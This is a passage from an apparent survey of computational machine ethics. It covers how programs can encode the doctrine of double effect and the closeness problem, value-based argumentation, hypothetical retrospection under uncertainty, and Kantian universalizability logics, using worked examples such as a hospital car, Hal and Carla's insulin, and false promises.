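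This rule is stricter than double effect in some cases and more lenient in others. It can forbid an act that harms nobody. For example, Bob gives Alice flowers only because her delight will please Celia. Everyone is better off, but the act is impermissible because Bob has treated Alice as a means without making her happiness one of his goals. The rule also permits a man to have his leg amputated to save his life, because he benefits from the goal. Bentzen and Lindner note that double effect, strictly speaking, never allows a harmful means. By the same reasoning, their rule would permit frightening the car's owner if he were the patient.

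The rule is also very demanding. Bentzen and Lindner say that someone who takes a taxi has to count the driver's earnings among his goals. Similarly, if the model records that calling an ambulance affects the crew, the call would be impermissible unless the caller also intended something good for them, such as their wages, which few callers have in mind.

The two definitions also permit Bob to watch Alice drown, since he is not using her for anything. Bentzen and Lindner therefore add a rule that an agent should choose, from the permissible acts, one whose goals benefit the most people. They could not handle Kant's example of a man who neglects his talents, because his laziness uses nobody, and enjoying life benefits him just as making art would. They also leave aside Kant's universal-law test, which asks whether an agent could want everyone to act on his maxim.

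### Describing the harm more finely

All these tests depend on how the programmer has divided events into separate facts. Philippa Foot illustrated the underlying problem with a story about explorers who have dynamite and are trapped in a cave because a fat man is stuck in the exit. She imagines them claiming that they did not want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces" (quoted by Fischer, Ravizza and Copp in *Quinn on Double Effect*). Foot thought that defenders of double effect would rightly reject this excuse but have difficulty saying where to draw the line.

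Philosophers call this the closeness problem. Black (2019), in *Closeness, conscience, and best interests*, quotes Ralph Wedgwood's observation that it also affects the footbridge case. Someone who pushes the man could claim to intend only that he collide with the trolley, because the plan would still have worked if the man had miraculously survived. Stuchlik (2021), in *The Closeness Problem*, states the general objection that intentions are so fine-grained that an agent hardly ever needs to intend a harm.

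A programmer can produce this problem with one extra line. Here are two ways to describe the threat:

```
coarse    threaten    starts:  the owner is afraid
          hand over   needs:   the owner is afraid

fine      threaten    starts:  the owner expects violence
                               the owner is afraid
          hand over   needs:   the owner expects violence
```

The owner's fear is a means in the coarse version but a side-effect in the fine version. If the program deletes the fear in the fine version, the owner still hands over his keys because he expects violence if he refuses. The program will therefore permit the threat unless the programmer assigns a negative value to the expectation of violence or to threatening someone.

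The published models make such choices too. In the footbridge model of Lindner and colleagues, the man is either on the bridge or "dead on the track", so being on the track and being dead are a single fact. If the programmer splits them, so that his being on the track stops the tram and his being dead has no further effect, his death becomes a side-effect. Pushing him would still be impermissible, but only because the act has a negative value. In HERA's boat model, going overboard and dying are already separate facts, and only going overboard keeps the boat afloat. The program would therefore permit the crew to throw the heaviest person into the sea even if he would otherwise have survived.

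Pruss (2020) describes one strategy for dealing with closeness, which is to broaden intentions so that an agent who intends something close enough to a harm counts as intending the harm. It is difficult to say how close is close enough. Delaney (2015), in *The Doctrine of Double Effect*, describes a pilot who bombs a city because the enemy commanders will surrender when their screens show the explosion. The deaths contribute nothing to the surrender, but the case seems much like terror bombing. Delaney had earlier proposed that an agent intends any foreseen harm that is a strong reason against acting. He now rejects this because it would also rule out ordinary attacks on military targets, where the civilian deaths are a strong reason against bombing too. In the hospital example, the same proposal would count stranding the owner as an intended harm.

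FitzPatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, instead separates harms that the agent's means constitutes from harms that it merely causes. Being blown to pieces is a way of dying, so the explorers can't intend one without the other. A library could include a special link for such cases, and the program would delete both facts together. This might work for the threat, since expecting violence is arguably a large part of being afraid. It is less helpful on the footbridge, where the collision seems to cause the man's death rather than constitute it.

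According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Warren Quinn replies that an act is harder to justify if the agent deliberately involves someone in something to further his own purpose and the person comes to harm partly as a result, even if the agent doesn't intend the harm itself. This covers the man on the footbridge and the frightened owner, however finely the programmer describes them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test has a similar advantage because it removes the whole person. Quinn's view also offers some support for the test's odd result about the threat, since the owner is stranded because the agent made him hand over his keys.

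A drawback of Quinn's reply is that it also makes some killings in self-defence harder to justify, as well as the act of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect his comrades, because he is deliberately using his own body. Quinn accepts that such acts can be permissible if the benefit is large enough. A program based on his view would therefore require a greater benefit to justify harmful means, rather than banning them absolutely.

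Delaney concludes that the closeness problem is "technically intractable" and that people have to rely on judgement in hard cases. If he is right, programmers have no general rule for how finely to describe a harm, and their own moral opinions may influence the choice. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say that someone brought about a result intentionally if they disapprove of the result. A programmer who thinks the threat is wrong might therefore write the coarse version without considering another. The deletion test does not have this bias, but it can't correct biased entries. The programmer could at least run the test on both versions and have the program return "not decidable" when the verdicts differ.

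## Comparing outcomes when values conflict or results are uncertain

Double effect permits a harmful side-effect only if the good outweighs it, so a program that applies the principle has to compare outcomes. The programs covered so far mostly do this by counting people or adding up numbers the programmer supplies. This works badly if people disagree about how much a stranded owner matters, or if nobody knows whether the ambulance will arrive in time. Some researchers therefore have the program build arguments for and against each act and work out which ones survive.

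### Arguments that appeal to values

Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, give every proposal to act the same form. In circumstances R, the agent should do A, because A leads to new circumstances S, which contain a goal G, which promotes a value V. For the parked car, the argument could be:

```
circumstances:      the patient must reach hospital within 30 minutes;
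                    a parked car is within reach
action:             take the car
new circumstances:  the patient is at hospital in time;
                    the owner is stranded
goal:               the patient is at hospital in time
value:              life
```

The new circumstances include everything that changes. The goal is the part of the change that the agent wants, and the value is the reason he wants it. A value here is something people care about, such as life or freedom, and is not expressed as a number.

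The argument stands until somebody raises a good objection. Atkinson and Bench-Capon list 17 critical questions for finding objections. Some concern the facts, such as whether the act is possible or whether another person will do their part. A library of means-ends rules is most useful for the questions about other methods and side effects.

| Critical question | A possible answer in the hospital case |
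|---|---|
| Could another act lead to the same new circumstances? | Threatening the owner |
| Could another act achieve the same goal? | Calling an ambulance |
| Could another act promote the same value? | Treating the patient on the spot |
| Does a side-effect damage the same value? | The owner is a midwife on her way to a birth |
| Does a side-effect damage a different value? | The owner loses the freedom to go home |

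Two related questions ask whether the act also promotes some other value, and whether it rules out a different act that would.

An answer can become a counter-argument with a value of its own. Researchers say that such an argument "attacks" the original. For example, "don't take the car, because the owner will be stranded" appeals to freedom and attacks the argument for taking the car, which appeals to life. An attack fails if the audience, meaning whoever ranks the values, prefers the attacked argument's value. In this example, the attack fails if the audience ranks life above freedom, and succeeds if it ranks freedom higher or ranks the two equally.

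The program then looks for a set of arguments that this audience can accept together. No argument in the set may defeat another, the set must defeat every outside argument that defeats one of its members, and no other argument can be added without breaking these rules. Statements of fact get the value "truth", which every audience must rank first, so nobody can reject a fact because they dislike it.

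Atkinson and Bench-Capon prove in *Value-based Argumentation* that each audience has exactly one such set, provided that no arguments with the same value attack each other in a circle. Different audiences can still have different sets, which Atkinson and Bench-Capon accept, following the philosopher John Searle. Beliefs about the past and present have to fit the one actual world, but people can choose between many possible futures. They can therefore agree on all the facts and still rationally disagree about what to do.

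### Hal, Carla and the lost insulin

Their main example involves two people with diabetes. Hal has lost his insulin through no fault of his own, has no time to buy more, and will die unless he takes some from Carla's house without permission. Carla will need her insulin later, but if either of them has money, someone can replace it before then.

Each person has two values at stake: life, and freedom, which a person loses by running out of money. Atkinson and Bench-Capon assume that every audience ranks a person's life above that same person's freedom. If the audience also treats Hal and Carla equally, the arguments lead to these verdicts:

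| Who has money | Should Hal take the insulin? | Should he compensate Carla? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | He can't |
| Only Carla | Yes | He can't |
| Only Hal | Yes | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Either choice is acceptable |

A different ordering of the values changes what Hal does. If he ranks his own life and freedom above both of Carla's, he takes the insulin in all four cases and never pays. If he ranks both of hers above both of his, he refuses to take it even when she could easily buy more. He then dies to save her the cost of replacing it, which Atkinson and Bench-Capon call an unnecessary waste.

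Hal also doesn't know whether Carla has money. If he has none, he can't tell whether he is in the first row or the second, which have opposite answers. Atkinson and Bench-Capon consider an act justified only if it is acceptable in every situation the agent might be in. By that standard, neither taking the insulin nor leaving it is certain to be right. They call taking it "excusable", because it would be too demanding to expect Hal to die when he might only be sparing Carla an expense.

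The "no" in the first row comes from the direction of the attacks. The values favour neither side, since either Hal or Carla will die whatever Hal does and the audience values their lives equally. The argument about Carla's death attacks the argument for taking the insulin, which does not attack back, and an attack succeeds when the values are equal. When both have money, the arguments for and against compensation attack each other, so the program finds two acceptable sets of arguments and leaves the choice open. When Atkinson and Bench-Capon later consider what the law should be, they treat the two possible deaths in the first row as equally bad. A programmer who agrees should make the arguments in that row attack each other too.

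Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, considers preferences between values subjective and looks for a firmer basis for ordering them in Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which runs from food and shelter up to self-fulfilment. He applies it to the fable of the ant, who works all summer, and the grasshopper, who plays. Food is a more basic need than solitary play, so working is right. In winter, the starving grasshopper asks the ant for the surplus food that the ant was going to use for a feast. Under the hierarchy, giving it away seems right, because food is a more basic need than the companionship of a feast. Bench-Capon objects that the grasshopper is only hungry because it chose to play. A ranking of needs doesn't show how someone came to be in need, so the program would have to get that from the story.

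### Judging a choice from each way it could turn out

The scheme does not explicitly include probabilities. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson developed a procedure for choosing under uncertainty, called hypothetical retrospection, in which the agent imagines each way a choice could turn out and looks back on the choice from there. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) explains it with one of his examples. Someone can have an apple, or toss a coin and win a holiday in Hawaii if it lands heads. If she tosses and wins, she has nothing to reproach herself for. If she tosses and loses, she has no apple, but she can still defend her choice because she had an even chance of something far better. If she takes the apple, she has to admit that she gave up that chance for very little, so she should toss the coin.

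Hansson avoids the word "regret" because people regret things they could not have foreseen. He asks whether the decision was flawed given what the agent knew when she made it. He also insists on comparing each act with its alternatives, since choosing one act always means choosing it instead of another.

Kolker and colleagues turned the procedure into a program. The programmer supplies the possible acts and, for each act, its branches, which are the sequences of events that could follow, with their probabilities. The program then does the following:

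1. For each branch, it creates an argument that the act was acceptable, given this result and how likely it was.
2. It compares each branch with the branches of the other acts. A branch of act A attacks a branch of act B if it turned out better by some moral principle and A was also the better bet by that principle beforehand.
3. For each act, it adds up the probabilities of the branches that nothing attacks. Kolker and colleagues call the total the act's acceptability, and the program chooses the act with the highest.

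A must also have been the better bet, so a reasonable gamble is not attacked just because it lost. Having the apple is better than losing the toss, but the apple was the worse bet, so it does not attack the gamble.

The program can use several principles at once, including some that compare numerical values and others that forbid certain states outright. The programmer can also sort values into classes, so that anything in a higher class counts for immeasurably more than anything in a lower one. For example, the program can prefer a holiday in Hawaii to an apple without the programmer having to decide how many apples the holiday is worth.

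### The library that knows which book to recommend

Kolker and colleagues tested the program on an imaginary university library run by a computer. The night before a test, a student searches for something to revise from. The system's records show that all the other students borrowed the same book. If the system recommends the book, it uses their data without their consent, and there is a 0.05 chance that they find out. There is a 0.6 chance that the student will use the book if it is recommended. Her chance of passing is 0.7 with the book and 0.3 without it.

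A recommendation therefore raises her chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.54 (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). Kolker and colleagues ran the program with five sets of values. The expected values below follow from their probabilities.

| What counts | Expected value of recommending | Expected value of ignoring the book | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing: 1 | 0.54 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Passing: 1; others find out: −1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | Recommend |
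| Passing: 1; others find out: −5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | Ignore |
| Others finding out is immeasurably more important than passing | No single total | No single total | Ignore |
| Passing: 1; misusing data is forbidden | 0.54 | 0.30 | Ignore |

In the last case, every branch of recommending the book involves misusing data, which ignoring the book would have avoided. All of those branches are open to attack, so recommending has an acceptability of 0. Ignoring the book is also open to attack, because the student then fails with probability 0.7 and a recommendation would have improved her chances. Ignoring the book has an acceptability of 0.3, so the program chooses it.

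The choices vary sensibly with the values, but Kolker and colleagues invented the probabilities and did not ask students or librarians what the library should do. In the first three cases, the program chooses the act with the higher expected value. This must happen when the only principle is a single numerical scale, because an act can attack another only if its expected value is at least as high, so nothing can attack the act with the highest. In such cases the procedure can provide reasons for the choice but can't change it unless the programmer adds a prohibition or a second class of values.

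### The hospital example in numbers

Suppose that the patient's timely arrival is worth 100, stranding the owner −5 and frightening him −20. These values are invented for illustration.

| Act | How it can turn out | Probability | Value | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call an ambulance | In time | 0.6 | 100 | 60 |
| | Too late | 0.4 | 0 | |
| Take the car | In time, owner stranded | 1 | 95 | 95 |
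| Threaten the owner | In time, owner stranded and frightened | 1 | 75 | 75 |

Nothing attacks taking the car. An ambulance that arrived in time would have been slightly better, but the ambulance had worse prospects. Both ways of getting the car attack the late ambulance. Quietly taking the car had a better outcome and better prospects than the threat, so it attacks the threat. The acceptabilities are therefore 1 for taking the car, 0.6 for the ambulance and 0 for the threat.

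The threat ranks second by expected value but last by acceptability. If there were no unattended car, the program would still choose the threat over the ambulance, because nothing would attack the threat and its acceptability would rise to 1. The program therefore has to repeat the whole comparison whenever an option disappears, instead of moving on to the option with the next-highest acceptability.

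Suppose the programmer adds a rule against taking other people's property, including keys obtained by a threat. Both ways of getting the car are certain to break this rule, while the ambulance option never breaks it.

| Act | Acceptability without the prohibition | Acceptability with it |
|---|---|---|
| Call an ambulance | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Take the car | 1 | 0 |
| Threaten the owner | 0 | 0 |

The argument for taking the car previously had no attackers, but now both ambulance branches attack it, even the one in which the patient arrives too late. The late ambulance branch is still attacked for its poor result, but the ambulance now has the highest acceptability, 0.6, so the program calls one. When two branches attack each other on different principles, these figures count both attacks, as Kolker and colleagues do in the library example. Their pseudocode cancels both attacks instead, which would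 raise the ambulance's acceptability to 1 without changing the choice.

The prohibition is nearly absolute. If the ambulance had only a 0.01 chance of arriving in time, its acceptability would be 0.01, and the program would still rank it above taking the car. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's method can instead treat the prohibition as an argument, based on respect for property, that attacks the argument for taking the car. This attack would fail for any audience that puts life first.

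### From single acts to plans

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the Manchester group, lets the programmer rank moral theories. When one theory is used to attack a plan in favor of another plan, the attack fails if a higher-ranking theory favors the first plan. In the hospital example, the program would take the car if the numerical values ranked above the prohibition, and call an ambulance if the prohibition ranked equal or higher.

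The new program also compares whole plans, which specify what to do in each situation at each moment. It first discards every plan that another plan beats on at least one moral consideration and matches on the rest. It then applies the arguments to the remaining plans and picks the one with the lowest "non-acceptability", a score that rises with the probability of a bad history and the number of attacks on it. The programmer can also set a budget for ordinary resources such as time or money. Kolker and colleagues point out that without a budget, a program managing a company's investments might give to charity until the company went bankrupt.

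They tested the program on a case in which two people, Hal and Carla, need insulin. Hal's next delivery is 200 minutes away, and he has a 0.6 chance of dying in every ten minutes he goes without insulin. He can wait, or go to Carla's house and search for hers, with some risk of arrest. If he takes it, Carla has a 0.1 chance of dying in every ten minutes.

| What the program considers | What Hal should do | Non-acceptability |
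|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare, ranked equally | Steal | 0.109 |
| Hal's welfare first | Steal | 0 |
| Carla's welfare first | Wait at home | 0 |
| Both, and a ban on stealing, all ranked equally | Steal | 0.237 |

The first score is above zero probably because Hal may steal the insulin and die anyway, and the theft would then be hard to defend. In another run, the ban allowed theft with compensation. Hal then left Carla as much money as he could, and the score was 0.147. Carla's welfare also ranked lower in that run, so compensation may not account for the whole difference from 0.237.

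This is a fairly easy test of moral balance, because at these odds Hal's chance of surviving a 200-minute wait is about one in 90 million, and stealing is nearly his only hope. But it shows how much the verdict depends on background facts. With equal concern for both people and no money on either side, Atkinson and Bench-Capon's arguments favor leaving the insulin, because in their model Carla is certain to die without it. In the later model she is only at risk, and Hal replaces her insulin after his delivery.

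Each run took less than a tenth of a second, but the problem had only 286 combinations of situation and time. The number of histories can grow exponentially with the length of the plan, and Kolker and colleagues recommend the method for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

### When people accept a broken rule

An agent that reasons about values can sometimes justify breaking a rule. Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, prefer this approach to making forbidden acts unavailable to the agent. If the agent is supposed to judge as people do, its builder needs to know when people think breaking a rule is justified.

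Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules*, studied this with the rule against jumping a queue. They recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read about people who wanted to skip the queue at a deli, an airport security check or a bathroom, and judged whether this was acceptable. The 25 cases included a deli customer who had dropped his spoon, another who wanted to buy a soda, and a third who was diabetic and urgently needed sugar. Participants also rated how much better or worse off each queue-jumper would be, and how the people waiting would fare.

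Participants' acceptance of queue-jumping varied by degrees from case to case, and no simple rule explained it, such as letting people skip the queue whenever they wanted something other than its main service. Participants were less likely to accept queue-jumping the worse it was for the people waiting. Their judgements were most strongly linked to their ratings of what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same. How much the queue-jumper stood to gain had no detectable effect.

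The queue-jumper's purpose affected how participants rated the costs to others, so it may influence their judgement through those costs. Awad and colleagues did not report a separate test of whether purpose also matters directly. Location seemed to matter directly, since participants judged queue-jumping at the airport differently from queue-jumping at the deli or the bathroom. This could mean people sometimes apply a fixed rule to a place without working out the costs.

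The question about the queue-jumper's gain may have failed to measure need. According to the analysis, participants' ratings of that gain did not depend on the reason for skipping the queue, although a diabetic who urgently needs sugar surely gains more than someone who just wants a soda. The study also does not show that people ignore benefits in general. In the hospital case, the patient gains most, not the driver who breaks the rule, and far more is at stake than a few minutes' delay.

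Awad and colleagues built a model in which features of the situation affect people's estimates of the consequences, and both the features and the estimates can affect people's judgements. In the journal version, *When is it acceptable to break the rules* (2024), they found that an instance of this model predicted participants' judgements more accurately than standard machine-learning methods.

### Outcomes that cannot be ranked

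The queue model leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. It builds on conditional preferences such as "red wine rather than white if there is meat", each of which compares outcomes that are otherwise alike. It therefore doesn't rank jumping a queue at an airport against jumping one at a deli, which is harmless because nobody has to choose between the two.

Gaps are more serious when one person has to choose between the outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* describes a student in occupied Paris who asked Jean-Paul Sartre whether to stay with his mother, who would otherwise be alone, or join the Free French forces in England. Sartre used the case to express doubt that reasoning could answer such a question.

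The student's options do not seem to be exactly equal. If they were, any small advantage, such as a slightly safer route to England, would settle the matter, and it probably wouldn't. A program that records them as a tie would therefore let small advantages decide too easily. Kolker and colleagues' classes of value, by contrast, make some comparisons too one-sided. If a holiday is in a higher class than apples, the slightest chance of a holiday outweighs a lifetime's supply of apples, which Kolker and colleagues admit is hard to justify.

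Whether "not decidable" is a defect depends on what the program is for. A robot whose program returns no verdict will probably stand still, which can be the worst option. Its programmer should add a fallback and label it as one, so that nobody mistakes it for a moral conclusion. For a program that models human judgement, such as Holmes's, leaving some outcomes unranked can be correct, because people are sometimes torn too.

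When a program does not rank two acts and permits both, it leaves the decision to the person concerned. Atkinson and Bench-Capon defend this for the case where neither Hal nor Carla has money. They examine four possible laws and find that no law both treats the two equally and leads to the best available result in every situation. They conclude that when one of the two must die, Hal should make the choice, not the state. A critic could reply that this gives the decision to the person who gains most from taking the insulin and gives Carla no say.

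A program without a ranking of values will abstain too readily, in exactly the cases where people want help. It can often do better by trying a range of values and reporting which comparisons hold throughout. Quietly taking the car is better than threatening the owner under any values that count fear as a harm. Taking the car has a higher expected value than calling the ambulance as long as the harm of stranding the owner is below 40, on a scale where the patient's timely arrival is worth 100. Most people would probably put the harm below 40 if the owner only has to wait for a taxi, but not if she is a midwife on her way to a difficult birth. In the library case, the choice changes when being found out is 4.8 times as bad as passing is good, so a small change in the estimate could reverse a verdict that assumes a ratio of 5. The program could report that threshold and let the university decide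 whether the harm of being found out exceeds it.

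## Testing an act by imagining that everyone did it

Awad and colleagues' participants seemed to judge queue-jumping partly by what would happen if everyone did it. Kant based a moral test on a similar idea. In its best-known version, an agent may act on a maxim only if he can at the same time will that everyone act on it. A maxim is the agent's principle of doing a certain action for a certain purpose, so it links a method to a goal, much like a means-ends rule. In one of Kant's examples, a man borrows money by promising to repay it, although he knows he won't. If everyone who needed money did this, lenders would stop believing such promises, and nobody could borrow money this way.

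The hypotheticals described so far change what one agent does. To apply Kant's test, the program instead assumes that everyone with the agent's goal uses the same method, and checks whether the method would still achieve the goal.

### Three views of how a machine could apply the test

Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, considers three views of how the test works: mere consistency, commonsense practical reasoning and coherency. Under mere consistency, the machine deduces actions from facts and rejects a maxim that leads to a contradiction. *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005) raises the worry that such a test may be vacuous, because it would forbid only maxims that obviously contradict themselves. The maxim "Make a false promise to get money" does not obviously contradict itself, and a contradiction appears only once the program has information about how lenders respond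 to lying.

Commonsense practical reasoning would supply such knowledge. It calls for a nonmonotonic logic, which is a logic that can handle default rules. The program might have this one:

```
a lender believes a promise to repay,
    unless he knows that borrowers generally lie
```

In ordinary circumstances, the program concludes that the lender will believe the promise. When it supposes that everyone who needs money lies, the exception applies and it withdraws the conclusion. Without the exception, it would still conclude that lenders believe such promises. If honesty were a condition instead, the program would need proof of honesty before drawing the conclusion, just as it would need proof that the bridge is open before calling an ambulance.

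On the coherency view, moral deliberation resembles belief revision, in which a reasoner restores consistency after learning something that conflicts with his beliefs. A machine built on this view would presumably check whether it could adopt a new maxim without giving up those it already holds.

### Olson's logic

*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson 2026) presents a logic called FULL, short for "Formula of the Universal Law Logic". Philosophers disagree about what kind of contradiction Kant had in mind. Some think a maxim fails if nobody could conceive of the action once everyone acted that way. This test rules out false promises, since the practice of promising would disappear, but not murder, which needs no social practice. Olson follows Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard, who hold that a maxim fails if its action would no longer be an effective means to its purpose once everyone acted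 that way. Whether the agent would like to live in the imagined world is irrelevant.

The logic has four main operators. In Olson's example, Karli needs money to travel and considers making Jan a false promise to repay a loan.

```
Does(karli, falsePromise(jan))
    Karli makes Jan a false promise

Causes(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli))
    her doing so brings it about that she has money to travel

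Wills(karli, HasTravelMoney(karli))
    she is committed to having money to travel

For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli))
    she makes the promise in order to have money to travel
```

The last line is Karli's maxim. The action can also be an omission, such as not helping someone. Six rules connect the operators.

| Rule | What it allows the program to infer |
|---|---|
| R1 | If an action causes a result and the agent does the action, the result holds |
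| R2 | An agent who wills something does not will its opposite |
| R3 | An agent who wills something also wills whatever follows from it |
| R4 | An agent who wills anything meets certain requirements, such as being alive |
| R5 | An agent who acts for a purpose does the action and wills the purpose |
| R6 | If an agent acts for a purpose, the action causes the purpose |

R6 is an idealization, since people often act for a purpose and fail. Olson assumes a rational agent, who must at least believe that her action is a means to her end.

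To turn a maxim into a universal law, the program replaces the names in it with variables. The agent, and anyone or anything named in the purpose, becomes "every". Whatever appears only in the action becomes "some". Otherwise the law would have the whole world making false promises to Jan. Karli's maxim becomes:

```
for every agent a1:
    if Wills(a1, HasTravelMoney(a1))
    then, for some agent a2, Does(a1, falsePromise(a2))
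```

If M is the maxim, UL(M) its universal law, *a* the agent and Γ the program's background knowledge, the test is:

```
M is permissible   if and only if   no contradiction follows from
                                    Γ,  Wills(a, UL(M))  and  Wills(a, M)
```

The agent thus wills that everyone act on the maxim and that she act on it too. If she would then have to will both that her action works and that it doesn't, the maxim is impermissible. An action is obligatory for a purpose if omitting it for that purpose is impermissible.

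### The false promise, line by line

Olson's proof uses three background facts:

- **B1.** Someone other than Karli wills to have travel money.
- **B2.** A promise to repay gets the promiser travel money only if the other person believes it.
- **B3.** People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones.

Each line below is something Karli wills. Each step from one line to the next uses R3, since she wills whatever follows from what she already wills.

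| Line | Karli wills that | Because of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to someone | The universal law |
| 2 | Somebody makes a false promise | Line 1 and B1 |
| 3 | Nobody believes promises to repay | Line 2 and B3 |
| 4 | No promise to repay gets anyone travel money | Line 3 and B2 |
| 5 | Her own false promise to Jan does not get her travel money | Line 4, since a false promise is a kind of promise |
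| 6 | She makes Jan a false promise in order to get travel money | Her maxim |
| 7 | Her false promise to Jan gets her travel money | Line 6 and R6 |

Lines 5 and 7 contradict each other, and by R2 she cannot will both. The maxim is therefore impermissible.

The proof is valid, but B3 is so strong that the universal law is unnecessary. Line 6 and R5 imply that Karli makes a false promise. By B3, nobody then believes promises, and by B2 no promise gets anyone travel money, which contradicts line 7. This shorter proof doesn't require anyone else to lie, so by its reasoning even a single liar in a world of honest people acts wrongly, because one lie destroys all trust and so can't work. In reality, lenders keep lending even though some borrowers cheat them, which is why false promises are tempting.

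Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches and plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most". A more realistic B3 might state that people believe promises only if most promisers are honest. One false promise would then not stop people from believing promises, and the proof would now need the universal law. But B1 would have to change too, because one other person who wants travel money isn't enough to make most promisers dishonest. The verdict would depend on how many people want travel money and how many honest borrowers there are.

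### Murder and refusing to help

Olson proves two more cases in the same way. In one, Karli murders a rival candidate to get a job and hold it securely. The background facts are that murder achieves this only if nobody murders the murderer, and that someone else wants to be hired instead of Karli. If everyone acted on her maxim, that person would murder her, so her method would fail. Here the universal law does contribute to the proof, because nothing else implies that anyone attacks Karli.

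In the other case, Karli never helps anyone, in order to have time for leisure. Everyone wants leisure, and everyone needs somebody's help to stay alive. If nobody who wanted leisure helped anyone, Karli would be dead, but by R4 she has to be alive to will anything. The maxim is therefore impermissible, and Olson concludes that Karli must help someone. The definition of obligation carries the purpose over from the forbidden maxim, so the formula for this obligation literally means that she must help someone in order to have leisure time, a reason for helping that nobody would give.

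In Olson's logic, the agent's duty depends on what the contradiction concerns. If it concerns the maxim's own purpose, as with promising and murder, the agent must never do the action for that purpose. If it concerns something that willing requires, such as being alive, she has a looser duty to help some people some of the time. A bystander who watches a patient for half an hour therefore fails the test if his principle is never to help. But if he helps others on other days, the looser duty may not require him to help this patient.

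Olson also describes a surgeon who cuts into a willing patient to save her life. Cutting would still save lives if every surgeon did it, so the maxim is permissible. This test distinguishes the surgeon from a murderer with a knife by their purposes, whereas a simple rule against harm would need an exception for surgery.

### Singh's proofs about lies and jokes

Four years earlier, Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, used about 100 lines of code to add a version of the test to a logic of obligation in Isabelle, a program that helps users construct and check proofs. Singh's maxims have three parts: the circumstances, the act and the goal. A maxim is effective if the goal comes about when the agent adopts it and doesn't come about when she doesn't. Olson's operator for causes requires only the first condition. The second can be too strict. If someone else's call would also have brought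 an ambulance, the agent's own call would not count as effective.

In Singh's proof that lying is wrong, the goal of a lie by definition requires somebody to believe it. If everyone utters a certain falsehood, nobody believes it, so lying fails when everyone does it. The goal of a joke does not require anyone to believe the story, so joking does not fail in this way, and Isabelle proves that it is permissible.

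Singh's assumption about trust errs in the opposite direction from Olson's, since it requires everyone to tell the same lie before trust is destroyed, while Olson's requires only one liar anywhere. The program can meet Singh's requirement because it treats a circumstance such as being short of cash as true or false of a whole world, not of one person, so when the circumstance holds, everyone who has adopted the maxim lies at once. If only the people who were short of cash lied, Singh's assumption would not apply and the proof would fail.

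Singh also discusses the best-known objection to Kant on lying. A murderer, Bill, comes to the door and asks for Sara, who is hiding inside. Korsgaard argues that Bill must be concealing his intentions, so the person who answers the door is lying to a liar. Singh adds several common-sense assumptions about whom Bill would believe, and Isabelle proves that the lie is permissible, but Singh notes that the proof does not use those assumptions because they are too weak to produce a prohibition. The program therefore permits the lie without confirming that Bill would still be fooled if everyone lied to people like him.

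To check how faithful the system was to Kant, Singh wrote eight tests, such as whether obligations can contradict each other and whether the system can prohibit natural acts like murder. The base logic without Kant's rule passed none, Moshe Kroy's 1976 formalization passed two, and Singh's passed all eight. Singh also used the tests to guide the work, so the results show that the system met its specification but not how it would judge new cases.

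### Leaving the facts to observation

Olson and Singh put the social facts into the proof as premises. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) propose that the program derive a factual question from the ethical principle and that somebody then find the answer. They represent an intended act as an "action plan", which consists of the agent's reasons and the action he thinks they justify. Under their generalization principle, the agent must be able to rationally believe that three things are possible together: everyone with these reasons does the action, the reasons still apply to him, and he does it too.

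In an example from Kim and colleagues, a shopper steals a watch from an open display because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, shops would install security measures and he could no longer get away with it, so his plan fails the test. Kim and colleagues suggest gathering evidence for the prediction about security by asking shop owners how they would respond to widespread theft.

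Another example is an ambulance that uses its siren and lights whenever they would shorten the journey, emergency or not. If other drivers would start to ignore sirens once every ambulance did this, the plan is unethical. Nobody has to decide in advance that misusing a siren is wrong, and the answer could differ between cities. But the evidence is hard to get, because researchers can observe how drivers respond to sirens today, but not how they would respond if every ambulance misused them.

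Kim and colleagues treat passing this test as necessary but not sufficient. An action plan must also produce at least as much expected benefit as the ethical alternatives, and it must respect autonomy, meaning it must not conflict with other people's ethical plans without their informed consent. These extra conditions account for harms that do not make a method self-defeating.

### Whether the test does without moral intuitions

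Olson claims that FULL can derive moral norms without built-in moral intuitions if it has enough non-moral background knowledge. In one sense this is correct, because none of B1 to B3 contains a moral term and the program has no rule that false promises are wrong. This distinguishes the program from systems in which the programmer labels an act as a violation of rights.

The programmer's choice of facts can still decide the verdict. If the programmer removes either B2 or B3, the contradiction disappears and the program permits the false promise, because it permits any maxim that does not lead to a contradiction. Someone who already thinks that false promises are wrong would notice and add the missing fact, but in an unfamiliar case nobody may notice. B3 also seems to have been written to complete the proof, since it is hard to see why else anyone would write that a single false promise destroys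 all trust.

The verdict also depends on how the purpose is described. Karli wants to be hired and to hold the job securely, and other murderers would take away that security. Suppose instead that she kills Jan out of hatred and her only purpose is that Jan be dead. If everyone who wanted someone dead killed them, killing Jan would still achieve that purpose. The program could reject the maxim only with a further premise, such as that somebody also wants Karli dead and would kill her first. Olson justifies comparable premises by arguing that Karli can never be certain that nobody shares her aims. With this premise the verdict is right, but the maxim fails more clearly the more likely it is that someone wants the murderer dead.

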